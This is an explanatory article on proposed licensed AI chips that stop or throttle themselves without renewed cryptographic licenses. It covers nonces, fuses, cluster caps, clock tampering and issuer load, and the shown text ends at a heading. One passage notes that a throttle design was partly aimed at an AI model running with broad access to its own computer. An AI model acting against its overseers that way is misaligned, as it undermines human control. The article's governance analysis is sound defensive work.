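# Licensed AI chips that refuse workloads above a permitted scale

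## What would a chip that limits its own use do?

A licensed AI chip is a proposed accelerator (the processor that does the arithmetic of AI training) that would work only while it holds a valid license. The license is a digitally signed message that permits one particular chip to do a set amount of work, or to work for a set time, after which the owner needs another. Some versions would also limit how many chips can work together on one job. Supporters hope such chips would make smuggled or stolen hardware worthless and help governments hold AI training below an agreed scale. No accelerator is known to enforce such a scheme today. The designs exist only on paper and rely on security features that chipmakers already ship for other reasons.

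A hypothetical company has 20,000 accelerators in one data center, and its licenses allow groups of at most 10,000. An engineer starts a job that uses all of them. Before two chips exchange data, each checks the other's cryptographic identity and the number of chips already linked. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes roughly this kind of check. The 10,001st chip cannot link to the others, so the job does not start.

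The engineer halves the job, and it runs for some days until the licenses run out. The issuing authority, here a regulator, has since lost confidence in the company and sends no new ones. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed firmware that makes the chip return an error message and compute nothing until a valid license arrives. The chip still has power and is undamaged. Nobody has sent it a command to stop. The owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block such a command, as Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Blocking messages doesn't get around the license requirement, because the chip must receive a new license before it will work again.

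### Many chips, one job

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Chips called accelerators do many thousands of these calculations at once. The best known are data-center GPUs, which descend from the graphics processors in gaming computers. The standard example in the literature is Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule about them need not affect phones or cars.

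*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines a "training run" as a workload, often spread across many chips, that uses large quantities of data to train a model to perform some task. A frontier training run can use more than 100,000 H100 chips, the example O'Gara and colleagues give.

These chips must exchange results at every step, and a chip does no useful work while it waits for them. In the simplest arrangement, each chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data, and then all the chips must average their corrections to the model before the next step can begin. If the model is too large for one chip's memory, the chips that share it must also pass intermediate results back and forth within every step.

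How long a chip waits for data from another chip depends on where the other chip is. Inside a server, direct links with many parallel lanes join the accelerators over very short distances. Nvidia rates these links on the H100 at 900 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Data for a chip in another rack has to leave through a network card, cross one or more switches and enter through a second card. A 400-gigabit card of the same generation carries about 100 gigabytes per second, also counting both directions. Newer Nvidia systems extend the fast links to a full rack of 72 chips, but speed still falls sharply outside the rack. Proposals to limit clusters mostly target these connections between chips, including an idea on which the US Commerce Department invited comment in 2023.

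### The size of a run

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. The size of a run follows from four quantities:

**total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds**

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the run. It stays well below 100%, largely because the chip spends time waiting. The reference chip for every calculation here has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about what an H100 reaches on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and runs at 40% utilization. It delivers 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, or about 3.5×10¹⁹ a day. Newer chips are faster, so the times below would be proportionally shorter on them.

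| Reference chips in the run | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 790 years | about 7,900 years |
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |

The two totals come from law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Neither rule limited the size of a run. Both relied on developers to report their own figures, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical mechanism for checking those figures under either rule.

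FLOP, a count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, a rate. The same executive order had a separate reporting threshold for computing clusters at 10²⁰ operations per second, the combined peak of 100,000 reference chips. That threshold applies to a cluster's peak speed, regardless of how long anyone runs it.

### Three different things to limit

A *stock ceiling* limits the number or total computing power of the accelerators that a country, a company or the world may hold. A *cluster cap* limits how many chips may work together on one job. A *per-run cap* limits the total FLOP for one training run. These limits constrain different terms of the formula, though people often speak of "compute limits" as if they were one policy.

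Suppose a treaty allows a country 100,000 reference chips and sets no other limit. Inspectors could in principle enforce that by counting the chips, which would need no special features. The country could still put all of them into one job and finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. A ceiling as high as the world's present stock would be far looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each performed like the reference chip and all of them could work on one job, which no existing network would permit, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under three and a half hours.

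With a cluster cap of 10,000 chips, the same run takes 289 days, so the cap delays the run, but an owner willing to wait can still finish it. The cap also doesn't prevent ten separate runs at once. A per-run cap of 10²⁵ FLOP halts a run at the same total whether the owner uses 1,000 chips or 100,000. But it doesn't limit the number of runs, and 100,000 chips could complete about 126 runs of that size in a year. It also requires much more capable hardware, because the chips have to pass a running total along with the half-trained model. Otherwise an owner could stop just below the limit, save the model and declare the rest a new run.

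Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Five include restrictions on the bandwidth or latency of chips' connections, three include offline licensing through firmware, and two would cap chip production. With offline licensing, the chip checks the license itself, without a permanent connection to the issuer.

### Security features that chips already have

A license scheme must detect forged licenses and stop the chip's owner from removing the check. The basic techniques for both are old and widely used.

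A chip can check licenses using *public-key signatures*. The issuing authority holds a secret number, the signing key, and publishes a second number that is mathematically linked to it. The authority uses the signing key to compute a signature for a message, such as a license. Anyone with the public number can confirm that the signature fits that exact message, but cannot produce a new one. The chip stores only the public number, so an owner who extracts it still cannot forge a license.

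*Firmware* is the low-level software that starts a device and manages its hardware. A manufacturer can update it without altering the silicon, so it is the quickest place to add a license check, but it is also an obvious place to attack one.

*Secure boot* blocks the crude version of that attack, in which the owner edits the license check out of the firmware. When the chip powers on, it verifies the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and does not start if the signature is invalid.

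The owner might instead try an older version that the manufacturer signed before license checks existed. *Rollback protection* prevents this by storing the lowest acceptable version number in secure memory, in a counter that can only go up. The chip rejects any earlier version.

Each of these checks depends on another component being sound. The chain of checks starts at the *root of trust*, a part of the hardware that software cannot alter. According to Ansari, the H100's root of trust relies on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture.

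*Remote attestation* lets someone check the result from a distance. The chip produces a report about itself, stating for instance which firmware version it is running, and signs it with a private key unique to that chip. The manufacturer keeps a record of the matching public keys, so a regulator can verify which chip produced the report and that nobody altered it on the way.

Much of this is in use. Petrie quotes Nvidia's product brief, which lists secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation among the H100's features, and CNAS found many of the needed functions on chips from AMD, Apple and Intel as well. But chipmakers built these features largely to protect an owner's data and machines from outsiders. Under a licensing scheme, the attacker may be the owner, who can work on the chip directly for as long as the budget allows. CNAS concluded that commercial versions are typically not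 designed to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access, and would need hardening first.

### Proof afterwards or prevention beforehand

The same hardware could serve two different policies. Petrie and colleagues distinguish *verification*, in which a chip's user proves something about its past or present use to another party, from *rules*, which make certain uses impossible.

For verification, each chip would issue a signed receipt for its share of the work. If three chips contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a model, their receipts could be combined to show that the model took X+Y+Z FLOP, and then reduced to a statement that the total was below some limit. The verifier would learn only that the developer kept to the limit. To enforce a rule, the chips would use the same tally but block the next operation once the total reached the limit. Petrie and colleagues argue that a chip that can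 check a claim internally can probably enforce it too, though they expect enforcement to be somewhat harder to build.

The choice between verification and prevention is mostly political. Verification leaves the owner free to break the limit and accept the consequences. That is a serious weakness when the limit is meant to stop someone from training a model, because the developer can copy the model before anyone imposes a penalty. Prevention does not depend on fear of punishment, but it gives whoever writes the rules an easy way to control every chip that enforces them. Petrie and colleagues describe a middle option called a binding commitment, in which owners voluntarily place their own chips under a rule for a fixed period, cannot lift it early, and can prove to others that it is in force. Two rival states might each accept such a commitment if the other did too.

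### From the 2024 reports to the designs of 2026

The idea took its present form in two reports from January 2024. CNAS proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance AI chip, which would block the chip if its firmware or operating license was out of date. RAND, a US research institute, published a related idea called "offline licensing", along with the "fixed set", a group of chips that communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. Worries about export controls, particularly smuggling to China, prompted both reports. Petrie's firmware design, which followed within months, was an attempt at the simplest version that could run on chips already sold.

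Later proposals were more ambitious. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) proposed FlexHEG, which would add an auditable rule-checking processor to each accelerator. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a fuller three-part study, published in April 2025. The last part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), shifted the focus from smuggling to agreements between states. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) went further and described a regulator or treaty body that sets FLOP quotas and can pause AI development by declining to renew them. In September 2025, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed moving the lock from firmware into the silicon, with thousands of small circuits that each need their own authorization.

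All of this remains on paper or in simulation. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness. Ansari gave on-chip metering of computation and hardware off-switches the grade "requires R&D", which means the ideas are plausible but have no working prototypes, and rated chip-level limits on networking "speculative". *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, July 2026) showed that reducing a single memory resource to an eighth of its normal level could cut the performance of a simulated Nvidia A100, an older chip, by as much as 80%. The paper left open who should trigger the throttle.

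The most similar products in commercial use are feature licenses such as Intel On Demand, with which customers pay to unlock functions of a processor they already own. US lawmakers are considering a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, whose tracking mandate covers where a chip is but not how much it computes. The bill was still pending in mid-November 2026, when Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described it. Petrie thought in 2024 that firmware licensing could reach new and existing chips within twelve months in the best case. More than two years later, no chipmaker is known to have shipped it.

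## How does a renewable license stop a chip from working?

A licensed chip and its issuing authority exchange two short messages at every renewal, and the chip's owner carries both of them. The fullest account of the exchange is in the off-switch design that Petrie published in 2025. It has six steps:

1. The chip generates a nonce, a long random number that it will use only once.
2. The owner passes the nonce to the issuing authority.
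3. If the authority approves, it signs a license for that nonce with its signing key and sends it back. If it doesn't approve, it sends nothing.
4. The chip uses the authority's public key to check that the signature is genuine and fits the nonce.
5. If the license passes, the chip adds a set amount to its usage allowance, which is just a number in a counter.
6. Each operation takes one off the allowance. At zero the chip stops, and it needs a new license before it will start again.

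The counter also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a new chip cannot compute until its first license arrives. Restarting a chip does not give its owner any extra computation.

Neither the nonce nor the license needs to be secret. The owner can read and copy a license, but it works for only one nonce on one chip. The owner can't write a new license without the signing key, and can't reuse an old one unless the chip produces the same nonce again. Without nonces or some other record of past licenses, the owner could save one license and reuse it every week for years, because its signature would still be valid.

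Petrie's nonce is 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4×10³⁸ different numbers. In a footnote, Petrie estimates how likely a fresh nonce is to match one that the authority has already approved. The estimate assumes 1,000 nonce-generating circuits on each chip, a million chips, and two licenses a day for each circuit over five years. That makes 3.65×10¹² past licenses, though the footnote gives 36×10¹², which would be about right for 10,000 circuits per chip. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because even with the larger number the chance of a match is about 10⁻²⁵ per nonce. An owner who restarted the chip every second for five years would get about 160 million tries and almost certainly no match.

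That calculation assumes the nonces are random. An owner who could bias the random-number generator towards a few values could collect licenses for those values and reuse them. Petrie proposes mixing several sources of randomness, so that biasing one isn't enough.

### Why the chip stops by default

A renewable license works like a deadman's switch. The chip stops working unless the authority renews its license, just as a train's brakes come on when the driver lets go of a handle. The design doesn't rely on an "off" signal because Petrie sees no reliable way to get one to the chips that a regulator most wants to stop. Those chips may be smuggled, in an unknown place, behind shielding and off the internet.

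A regulator can use renewable licenses to disable individual chips. If inspectors visit a data center and find 50 chips missing, the regulator can stop issuing licenses for those 50, wherever they are. Petrie suggested this in the 2024 firmware paper, and also suggested that regulators could withhold licenses generally if someone discovered very dangerous capabilities in a new AI system.

A chip that can't renew its license stops working, whether the authority refused the renewal or a cable broke. If the authority's servers fail, every chip uses up its allowance and stops, including those of owners who have done nothing wrong. Petrie would make licenses last for days, which leaves time to repair the connection or to carry nonces and licenses by satellite link or on a storage device. But with a longer license, a chip keeps working for longer after the authority decides to stop it, because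 it runs until its current allowance is used up. Destroying every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips permanently, so Petrie wants backups in several places.

### A version for chips already sold

The 2024 design puts the license check in firmware and normally uses no nonce. A license is a small file containing the ID of one chip, a number of clock cycles and a serial number. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which last about eight days at 1.41 billion cycles per second, the clock speed of Nvidia's A100.

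After secure boot, the firmware looks in the chip's memory for an unused license. It checks that the license has the right chip ID, a genuine signature and a sensible number of cycles (not negative, for example). It also checks that the serial number is higher than that of any license the chip has used before. If the license passes, the firmware records the new serial number, adds the cycles to the chip's allowance and lets the chip work.

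Serial numbers are more convenient than nonces because the owner can load several licenses in advance and the chip doesn't have to generate a request each time. But an owner can also hoard licenses in case the authority stops issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the authority ask for a signed report from the chip, showing that it has used its old licenses, before granting more.

A requirement that is harder to meet is memory that the owner cannot rewrite. With ordinary flash memory, the owner could copy the contents, use a license and then restore the copy, which would erase the chip's record of having used the license. Signing the record doesn't help, because the restored copy has a valid signature too. The owner also loses the unused part of a license when the chip powers off, because a stored balance could be copied and restored in the same way.

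Petrie would record used licenses in fuses, tiny links that the chip can permanently burn. An existing chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license burns one fuse and lasts eight days, 100 fuses would last a little over two years. Larger licenses would make the fuses last longer. A chip with no suitable memory could instead use the nonce exchange and request a license every time it starts.

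Petrie rates firmware verification with rollback protection as highly important for this design, along with the hard-to-modify memory, unless the chip uses nonces instead. Remote attestation, redundant usage meters and some protection against tampering get a medium rating. According to Nvidia's product brief, the H100 has firmware verification with rollback protection. Rollback protection needs secure memory, so Petrie infers that the H100 also has the hard-to-modify memory. The inference seems sound, but it is based on a product brief and not a test, and Petrie could not tell how much of that memory is free.

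Writing the firmware seems easier than getting it onto chips that people already own. Petrie roughly guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and something more robust would take six. But an owner who never installs the update has a chip that works without licenses. Petrie suggests that governments compel the update, or that owners who refuse it lose their warranty or their easy access to future chips. These measures would do little to persuade an owner who smuggled the chips.

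If the manufacturer signs a firmware release with a flawed license check, a chip can keep running that release for as long as its rollback counter permits it.

### A gatekeeper module, and chips that slow to 1%

The security module that CNAS proposed would check that a chip has up-to-date firmware as well as a valid license. If someone found a flaw in the firmware, the owner would have to install the fix or lose the use of the chip.

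CNAS proposed starting with a license check in firmware for chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling. Later chips would show traces of tampering, and eventually chips would withstand it. CNAS estimated that adequate hardware security would take leading firms between 18 months and four years. According to Ansari, CNAS also estimated in the same report that it would take a further four years before enough of the world's chips had it. This staged approach is attractive because, as Rohlf (2024) wrote in an essay on the CNAS and RAND reports, firmware is cheaper and more flexible, while hardware is harder to defeat.

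O'Gara and colleagues, who include the RAND report's lead author, divide RAND's offline licensing into licenses, meters and throttling actions. The meter could count arithmetic operations, data sent to memory or to other chips, energy, or clock cycles. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time. They poorly reflect how much arithmetic a chip has done, but that hardly matters if the only aim is to switch the chip on or off.

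Using several meters together would make cheating harder. If a chip draws full power while its count of operations barely rises, somebody has probably tampered with the counter, and the chip could cancel the rest of its allowance.

A chip without a valid license takes a throttling action, which might restrict one function, such as transfers to memory, or everything at once. According to Ansari, the chips in RAND's proposal would fall to 1% of their computing performance. RAND compared this to Intel charging customers to unlock processor features.

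For most purposes, slowing a chip to 1% of its normal speed is as effective as turning it off. At that speed, 10,000 reference chips do the work of 100, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 7.9 years instead of 29 days. But a state with a million unlicensed chips would still have the computing power of 10,000 licensed ones, if it could network them all and pay for the electricity.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

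With firmware checks or security modules, an attacker who defeats one component unlocks the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design instead distributes the licensing check across thousands of small circuits on the chip, which Petrie calls security blocks. Each block generates its own nonce, verifies its own license and keeps its own allowance.

Each block also does a small job that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data according to the first bit of an address. When a block's allowance reaches zero, it stops doing that job, and any computation that passes through it fails. The chip has no single "licensed" signal for an attacker to fake. To use the chip without licenses, an attacker would have to disable the allowance checks in most of the blocks without damaging the blocks' useful circuits.

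This works only if every useful path through the chip includes at least one block. Otherwise the owner could rewrite the software to use only the unguarded parts. Petrie proposes that auditors check the physical layout to confirm that every route for data and computation passes through several blocks.

The blocks take up very little of the chip. The largest part of each is the circuit that verifies signatures, at about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each. Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000 transistors. For 10,000 blocks on an H100:

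**40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million transistors**

**400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%**

This is a share of the chip's transistors, and it equals the share of the area only if the blocks are packed as densely as the rest of the chip. Even if they took up twice the space, they would occupy only 1% of the area.

Adding blocks increases the communication burden faster than the silicon burden. Petrie estimates that the nonces take up about 10 kilobytes of output, which would cover roughly 600 blocks at 16 bytes per nonce. With 10,000 blocks, the output would be 160 kilobytes per chip, or 3.2 gigabytes for a company with 20,000 chips. Most data centers could easily send that much, but it would be harder for one that has cut itself off from outside networks to prevent theft, because its staff would have to let out a file of random-looking numbers without an easy way to tell whether it contained anything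 else.

At Petrie's rate of two licenses a day per block, the authority would need to produce about 230,000 signatures every second for a million such chips. Signing one message for many blocks would reduce that number, but each block would then need extra circuitry to find its own nonce in the message.

Petrie also proposes using several kinds of block on the same chip, so that one unexpected discovery doesn't defeat them all. Some would replace the random nonce with a counter made of fuses, which would need about 2,000 fuses for five years of daily licenses. Others would replace public-key signatures, which future quantum computers might break, with a shared secret key.

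One kind of license uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authority a copy. The nonce specifies 50 of them, and a valid license must contain their values. After about 100 monthly licenses (a generous allowance for five years), the owner has seen at most half the secret, so around 25 of the 50 bits in a new request are still unknown. Guessing them takes up to 2²⁵ tries, or about a year at one try per second. That estimate looks optimistic, because an owner who can restart the chip to get a different request could repeat this until most of the requested bits are known, then guess the rest much sooner.

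Redundant blocks protect the lock but make the chip less reliable. Suppose that a single faulty block makes the chip unusable, and that each block has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year. With 10,000 blocks per chip, about 1% of chips would fail every year because of the lock alone. Petrie expects the usual methods of testing chip components to keep this risk down. The blocks would also complicate the chip's physical design, and they can't be added to existing chips. New accelerators take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the old ones.

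### Stopping or slowing

Both of Petrie's designs end in a complete shutdown of the chip. Ma and colleagues argue that this is too blunt, because it also halts harmless work on the same chip and makes sense only when a threat is certain and severe. They wanted a control that could respond proportionately to an uncertain threat. They were often more concerned about the AI model itself, running with broad access to the computer, than about a smuggler or a disobedient company.

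The throttle limits how much data reaches the chip's arithmetic circuits, without changing the circuits themselves. It can shrink the L2 cache, a pool of fast memory that all the chip's cores share, delay requests to it, or limit how often it responds. Each core also has a smaller memory of its own, confusingly called shared memory, and the throttle can limit how many sections of it work at once.

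Ma and colleagues tested these controls on a simulated A100 chip. The workloads came from the two phases of using a language model: reading the prompt, which the model does in large batches, and writing the answer, which it does one word or word fragment at a time. The table shows the loss of speed at the strongest setting, which is eight times normal for the delay and an eighth of normal for every other resource.

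| Control | Slowdown when reading | Slowdown when writing | Added one-bit storage cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Slower L2 cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Fewer L2 responses | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Fewer sections of core memory | 63% | 17% | none |

No single control works well on both phases, so a throttle for general use would need at least two. The paper did not simulate training. Like the reading phase, training consists largely of big matrix multiplications, so a smaller cache would probably slow it considerably, but that is a guess.

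The chip slows down quickly. The controls change level in a single clock cycle, and performance settles within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. Ma and colleagues convert 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's clock speed it is 57 microseconds, roughly a thousandth of that.

They also ran six programs unrelated to language models, from scientific computing to graphics. The three cache controls slowed these far less than the AI workloads. Limiting the cores' own memory also slowed them far less, except for a simulation on a three-dimensional grid that relies heavily on that memory. Switching off some of the cores slowed nearly everything. Six programs is a small sample, but the result suggests that an authority could make a chip poor at AI while leaving it useful for other work.

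Whether that is an advantage depends on what the license is for. It would suit a university that has lost permission to run large models but still needs to simulate the climate. It would do little against smuggling, because a buyer might well pay for a chip that runs at a fifth of its normal speed. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 such chips would take about 145 days instead of 29. To deter smuggling, an expired license has to slow the chip much more than that, and RAND's 1% is closer to what is needed.

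Slowing a chip is also more disruptive in a large cluster than when the chip runs alone. Because chips in a training run wait for one another, one chip at 1% speed could hold up 9,999 others until someone found and removed it. For a cluster's owner, the main benefit of a throttle over a full stop may be the warning it gives. A chip that slowed a little as its allowance ran low would give operators time to save the model and chase up a late renewal.

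The throttle that Ma and colleagues designed currently leaves the chip at full speed until a trigger arrives. They acknowledge that someone might intercept or block an external trigger, a problem that licenses avoid. A designer could connect the throttle to a usage allowance, so that the chip dropped to its lowest setting when the allowance ran out and sped up again when a new license arrived. But a single control signal determines the throttle's setting, so an attacker would need to defeat only that signal unless the designer also divided it among many separate circuits.

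## How long should a license last, and how does an offline chip know it has expired?

A license can expire on a set date or after a set amount of work. An expiry date is easy to write into a contract and stops every chip on the same day, busy or idle, but an offline chip then needs a clock that its owner can't stop or set back. A license for a fixed number of operations or clock cycles needs only a counter. However, outsiders can't predict when the counter will reach zero, because an owner who runs the chips at half pace makes the license last twice as long.

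The choice between a quantity and a date depends on what the issuing authority wants to prevent. A quantity works better for limiting how much training an owner can do after a refusal, because the size of a training run is also a quantity. If the authority wants a dangerous model to stop running by a particular day, it needs a date. A license could contain both and lapse at whichever came first, but the chip would then need a trustworthy clock and counter, and the clock is harder to build.

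### Clocks in the owner's hands

When an ordinary computer is off, it keeps the date with a quartz crystal, a small counter and a battery. A typical crystal drifts by perhaps ten minutes a year, which hardly matters for a license that lasts days. Tampering by the owner is a much bigger problem. Removing the battery resets the clock, and replacing the crystal with one that ticks at half speed makes a 30-day license last 60 days. Petrie noted in the 2024 firmware paper that AI chips probably have several hardware clocks, which a chip could compare to detect tampering. This works only while the chip has power, because only the battery clock runs when the chip is off.

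Companies that rent out films already face this problem. PlayReady, a Microsoft copy-protection system in commercial use, has subscription licenses that work much like the ones proposed for chips. When a subscriber pays for another month, the service issues a new license that expires a month later (Microsoft, *License and Policies*). The player must check the expiry date against a trusted clock and refuse the license if the date has passed. A player without such a clock may not handle time-limited licenses at all (Microsoft, *trusted clocks*). Microsoft also runs a time server from which players can set their clocks (Microsoft, *secure clock services*).

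Microsoft's *Best Practices for License Policies* recommends giving a license a start date, which makes cheating more awkward. Someone with a license for June gains nothing by setting the clock back to May. They could still set it back to 1 June at the end of every month, if the clock allowed it.

Engineering software has a similar check. RLM, a program that manages software licenses, looks for signs on the user's computer that someone has turned the clock back. According to chipmaker Microchip's manual page *LICENSE Line*, this check is fast but sometimes gives false positives. An error that annoys one engineer in design software could hold up a whole training run on an accelerator.

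None of this is good evidence that a clock would keep working in a data center whose owner wanted to defeat it. The owner of 100,000 accelerators would gain far more than someone who tampers with a home video player to watch a free film, and could hire specialists to do it.

A chip could instead get the time from outside, in signed messages that the owner can't forge but can withhold. Yesterday's message still has a valid signature today, and a chip that receives nothing newer can't tell that a day has passed. A signed time therefore proves only that the current time is no earlier than the one signed. To prove that a message is fresh, the chip would have to send out a nonce and wait for the answer, but if it can do that, it could just as well request a new license.

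Satellites could broadcast the time to everyone, though owners would probably have to install antennas. O'Gara and colleagues discuss authenticated signals, such as those from the EU's Galileo navigation system, mainly as a way to establish where a chip is. They add that even with these signals, the chip may need a secure clock nearby to defend against replays of old ones. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also lists a reliable real-time clock as a requirement for FlexHEG's rule-checking processor.

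Clocks also fit badly with Petrie's later design, which divides the lock among thousands of security blocks. The blocks can't each have a crystal and a battery, so they would have to share one time signal. An attacker who faked that signal would defeat all the blocks at once.

### Counters and power cuts

A counter must either keep its value when the power fails or lose it safely. Petrie's designs lose it, so every restart requires a new license, even if the chip received one an hour before.

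A chip that doesn't use random nonces must also remember which licenses it has already accepted. Some of the security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design keep this record in about 2,000 antifuses, tiny gaps in a circuit that a high-voltage pulse permanently closes. Five years of daily licenses use 1,826 of them.

That leaves 174 spare antifuses. A restart at a random moment wastes half a daily license on average, so the spares cover about 350 restarts, or more than one a week. That should be enough for a healthy chip, but a faulty chip that restarts ten times a day while technicians look for the cause would use them all up in under three weeks. A block that has closed its last antifuse can't accept another license, so the designer would want a much larger margin than Petrie's.

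The high voltage comes from outside the block, and Petrie warns that an attacker may be able to disable it. Using a license would then leave no record, so the owner could use it again. A block could guard against this by reading the antifuse back and crediting the license only if the antifuse's gap had closed.

Another option is to keep the chip powered at all times. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes this as an alternative to secure storage for chips that must keep a record of the certificates they have issued about their own work, since a chip under constant power could hold the record in ordinary memory. The same report describes a licensing variant in which the chip periodically shares its certificates and loses some functions if no confirmation arrives in the expected time. Each renewal then also collects the chip's certificates, and the license period determines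 how long an owner can go without sharing them before the chip loses those functions.

### What an owner can still do after a refusal

The sums from here on are illustrations and use the reference chip, which delivers 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. Suppose that a company has 100,000 of these chips. It renews every license, then stops reporting, and the authority refuses all further requests. Until the licenses run out, the company can do:

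**100,000 × 4×10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP per day**

After the authority tries to stop it, the company can still do about a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if its licenses last one day. With 30-day licenses it can do 1.0×10²⁶ FLOP, which is enough to train a very large model from scratch.

Shorter licenses reduce this leftover work but make two other problems worse. The table assumes that chips renew just before their licenses expire, with renewals spread evenly over time. The last column is for a million chips with 10,000 security blocks each.

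| License period | Work left to 100,000 chips after renewal | Chips that stop in a 12-hour outage at the issuer | Signatures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP | all | 231,000 |
| 1 day | 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP | 50% | 116,000 |
| 7 days | 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP | 7% | 16,500 |
| 30 days | 1.0×10²⁶ FLOP | 1.7% | 3,900 |

The work column assumes the worst case for timing, in which the refusal comes just after a renewal. If the refusal came at a random moment, the company could do half as much work on average. But the column may be too low for other reasons. It assumes 40% utilization, and better software could in theory raise the total by up to two and a half times without using more clock cycles. Newer chips also do more in each cycle. Separately, the company may already be close to finishing a run. If it has completed 90% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, it needs only another 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes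 2.9 days.

An owner who stores 30 one-day licenses can run a chip for as long as an owner with one 30-day license. The nonce exchange doesn't automatically prevent this stockpiling, because each license adds to the chip's allowance and an owner could request a day's worth of work every hour. Either the authority has to ration requests, or the chip has to reject licenses that would raise its allowance above a set limit.

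O'Gara and colleagues leave the right amount of work per license as an open research question. No single amount can suit every owner, because the leftover work grows with the number of chips. A company with 1,000 reference chips would need 289 days to do 10²⁵ FLOP, so monthly licenses would be short enough. An authority might reasonably give small owners long licenses and reserve short ones for the largest clusters, if it knew which chips each owner had.

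### Surviving an outage

Long licenses are less safe in an outage than the table suggests. With 30-day licenses, a 12-hour failure stops only 1.7% of chips, but in a job that uses 10,000 chips, that is 170 chips, and the rest have to wait for them. Owners would protect themselves by renewing early, so that each chip always had some licensed work in reserve.

That reserve limits how strict a scheme can be. If the authority wants honest owners to keep working through a three-day failure of its servers, every chip must always have permission for at least three more days of work. For 100,000 chips, this comes to 1.0×10²⁵ FLOP. Shortening the license from a day to an hour barely changes the total, because the owner still has the reserve. An authority that wants tighter control should therefore pay to make the issuing service more reliable, with several independent sites and delivery routes, before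 it shortens the licenses.

A reserve held as an allowance also disappears if the chip loses power. An earthquake that cut off both the electricity and the connection to the issuer would leave the owner with working chips but no license to use them. Under Petrie's 2024 design, unused licenses with serial numbers sit in ordinary storage and survive a power cut, but an owner planning to break an agreement would hoard them.

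Restarts create sudden peaks in demand. If a data center with 20,000 chips loses power, and each chip has 10,000 blocks, then 200 million blocks need licenses when it comes back. At 231,000 signatures a second, signing those licenses would occupy the whole issuing service for more than 14 minutes, while a million other chips were also waiting for licenses.

### The load on the issuer

The figure of 231,000 comes from two licenses a day for each block:

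**10,000 blocks × 1,000,000 chips × 2 = 2×10¹⁰ signatures a day**

**2×10¹⁰ ÷ 86,400 ≈ 231,000 signatures a second**

Assuming one secure signing device could produce 10,000 signatures a second, the authority would need 24 of them plus spares. For the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, it would need about 470. A large company could run such a service, but it would have to guard every device that can sign licenses.

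People could not review requests at this rate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that renewals could be automatic under normal conditions and refused only in cases such as when someone has moved the chip to a prohibited country.

With 1,000 blocks per chip, the number Petrie uses in one estimate, the load falls to 23,000 signatures a second, but an attacker has fewer blocks to disable. It might work better to renew 1,000 blocks on each chip twice a day and the other 9,000 once a month. The load would then be about 27,000 signatures a second, and a chip would still stop within half a day of being refused renewal, because it can't work without the first 1,000 blocks. An attacker who defeated those 1,000 could use the chip for up to a month before the rest expired.

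Batching reduces the load much further. The owner's computers could combine all of a chip's nonces in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until a single 32-byte fingerprint remains. The authority signs only that fingerprint. Each block receives the signature and about 14 intermediate results, enough to check that its own nonce was included in the fingerprint. A million chips would then need 23 signatures a second.

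But the authority would no longer see the individual nonces, so an owner could include nonces from smuggled chips. Blocks could limit this by rejecting any proof with more than 14 steps. One signature would then cover at most 2¹⁴, or 16,384, blocks, which is still enough for 1.6 chips. If a chip had 8,192 blocks and the limit were 13 steps, there would be no room for extra blocks.

### Sites that have no connection

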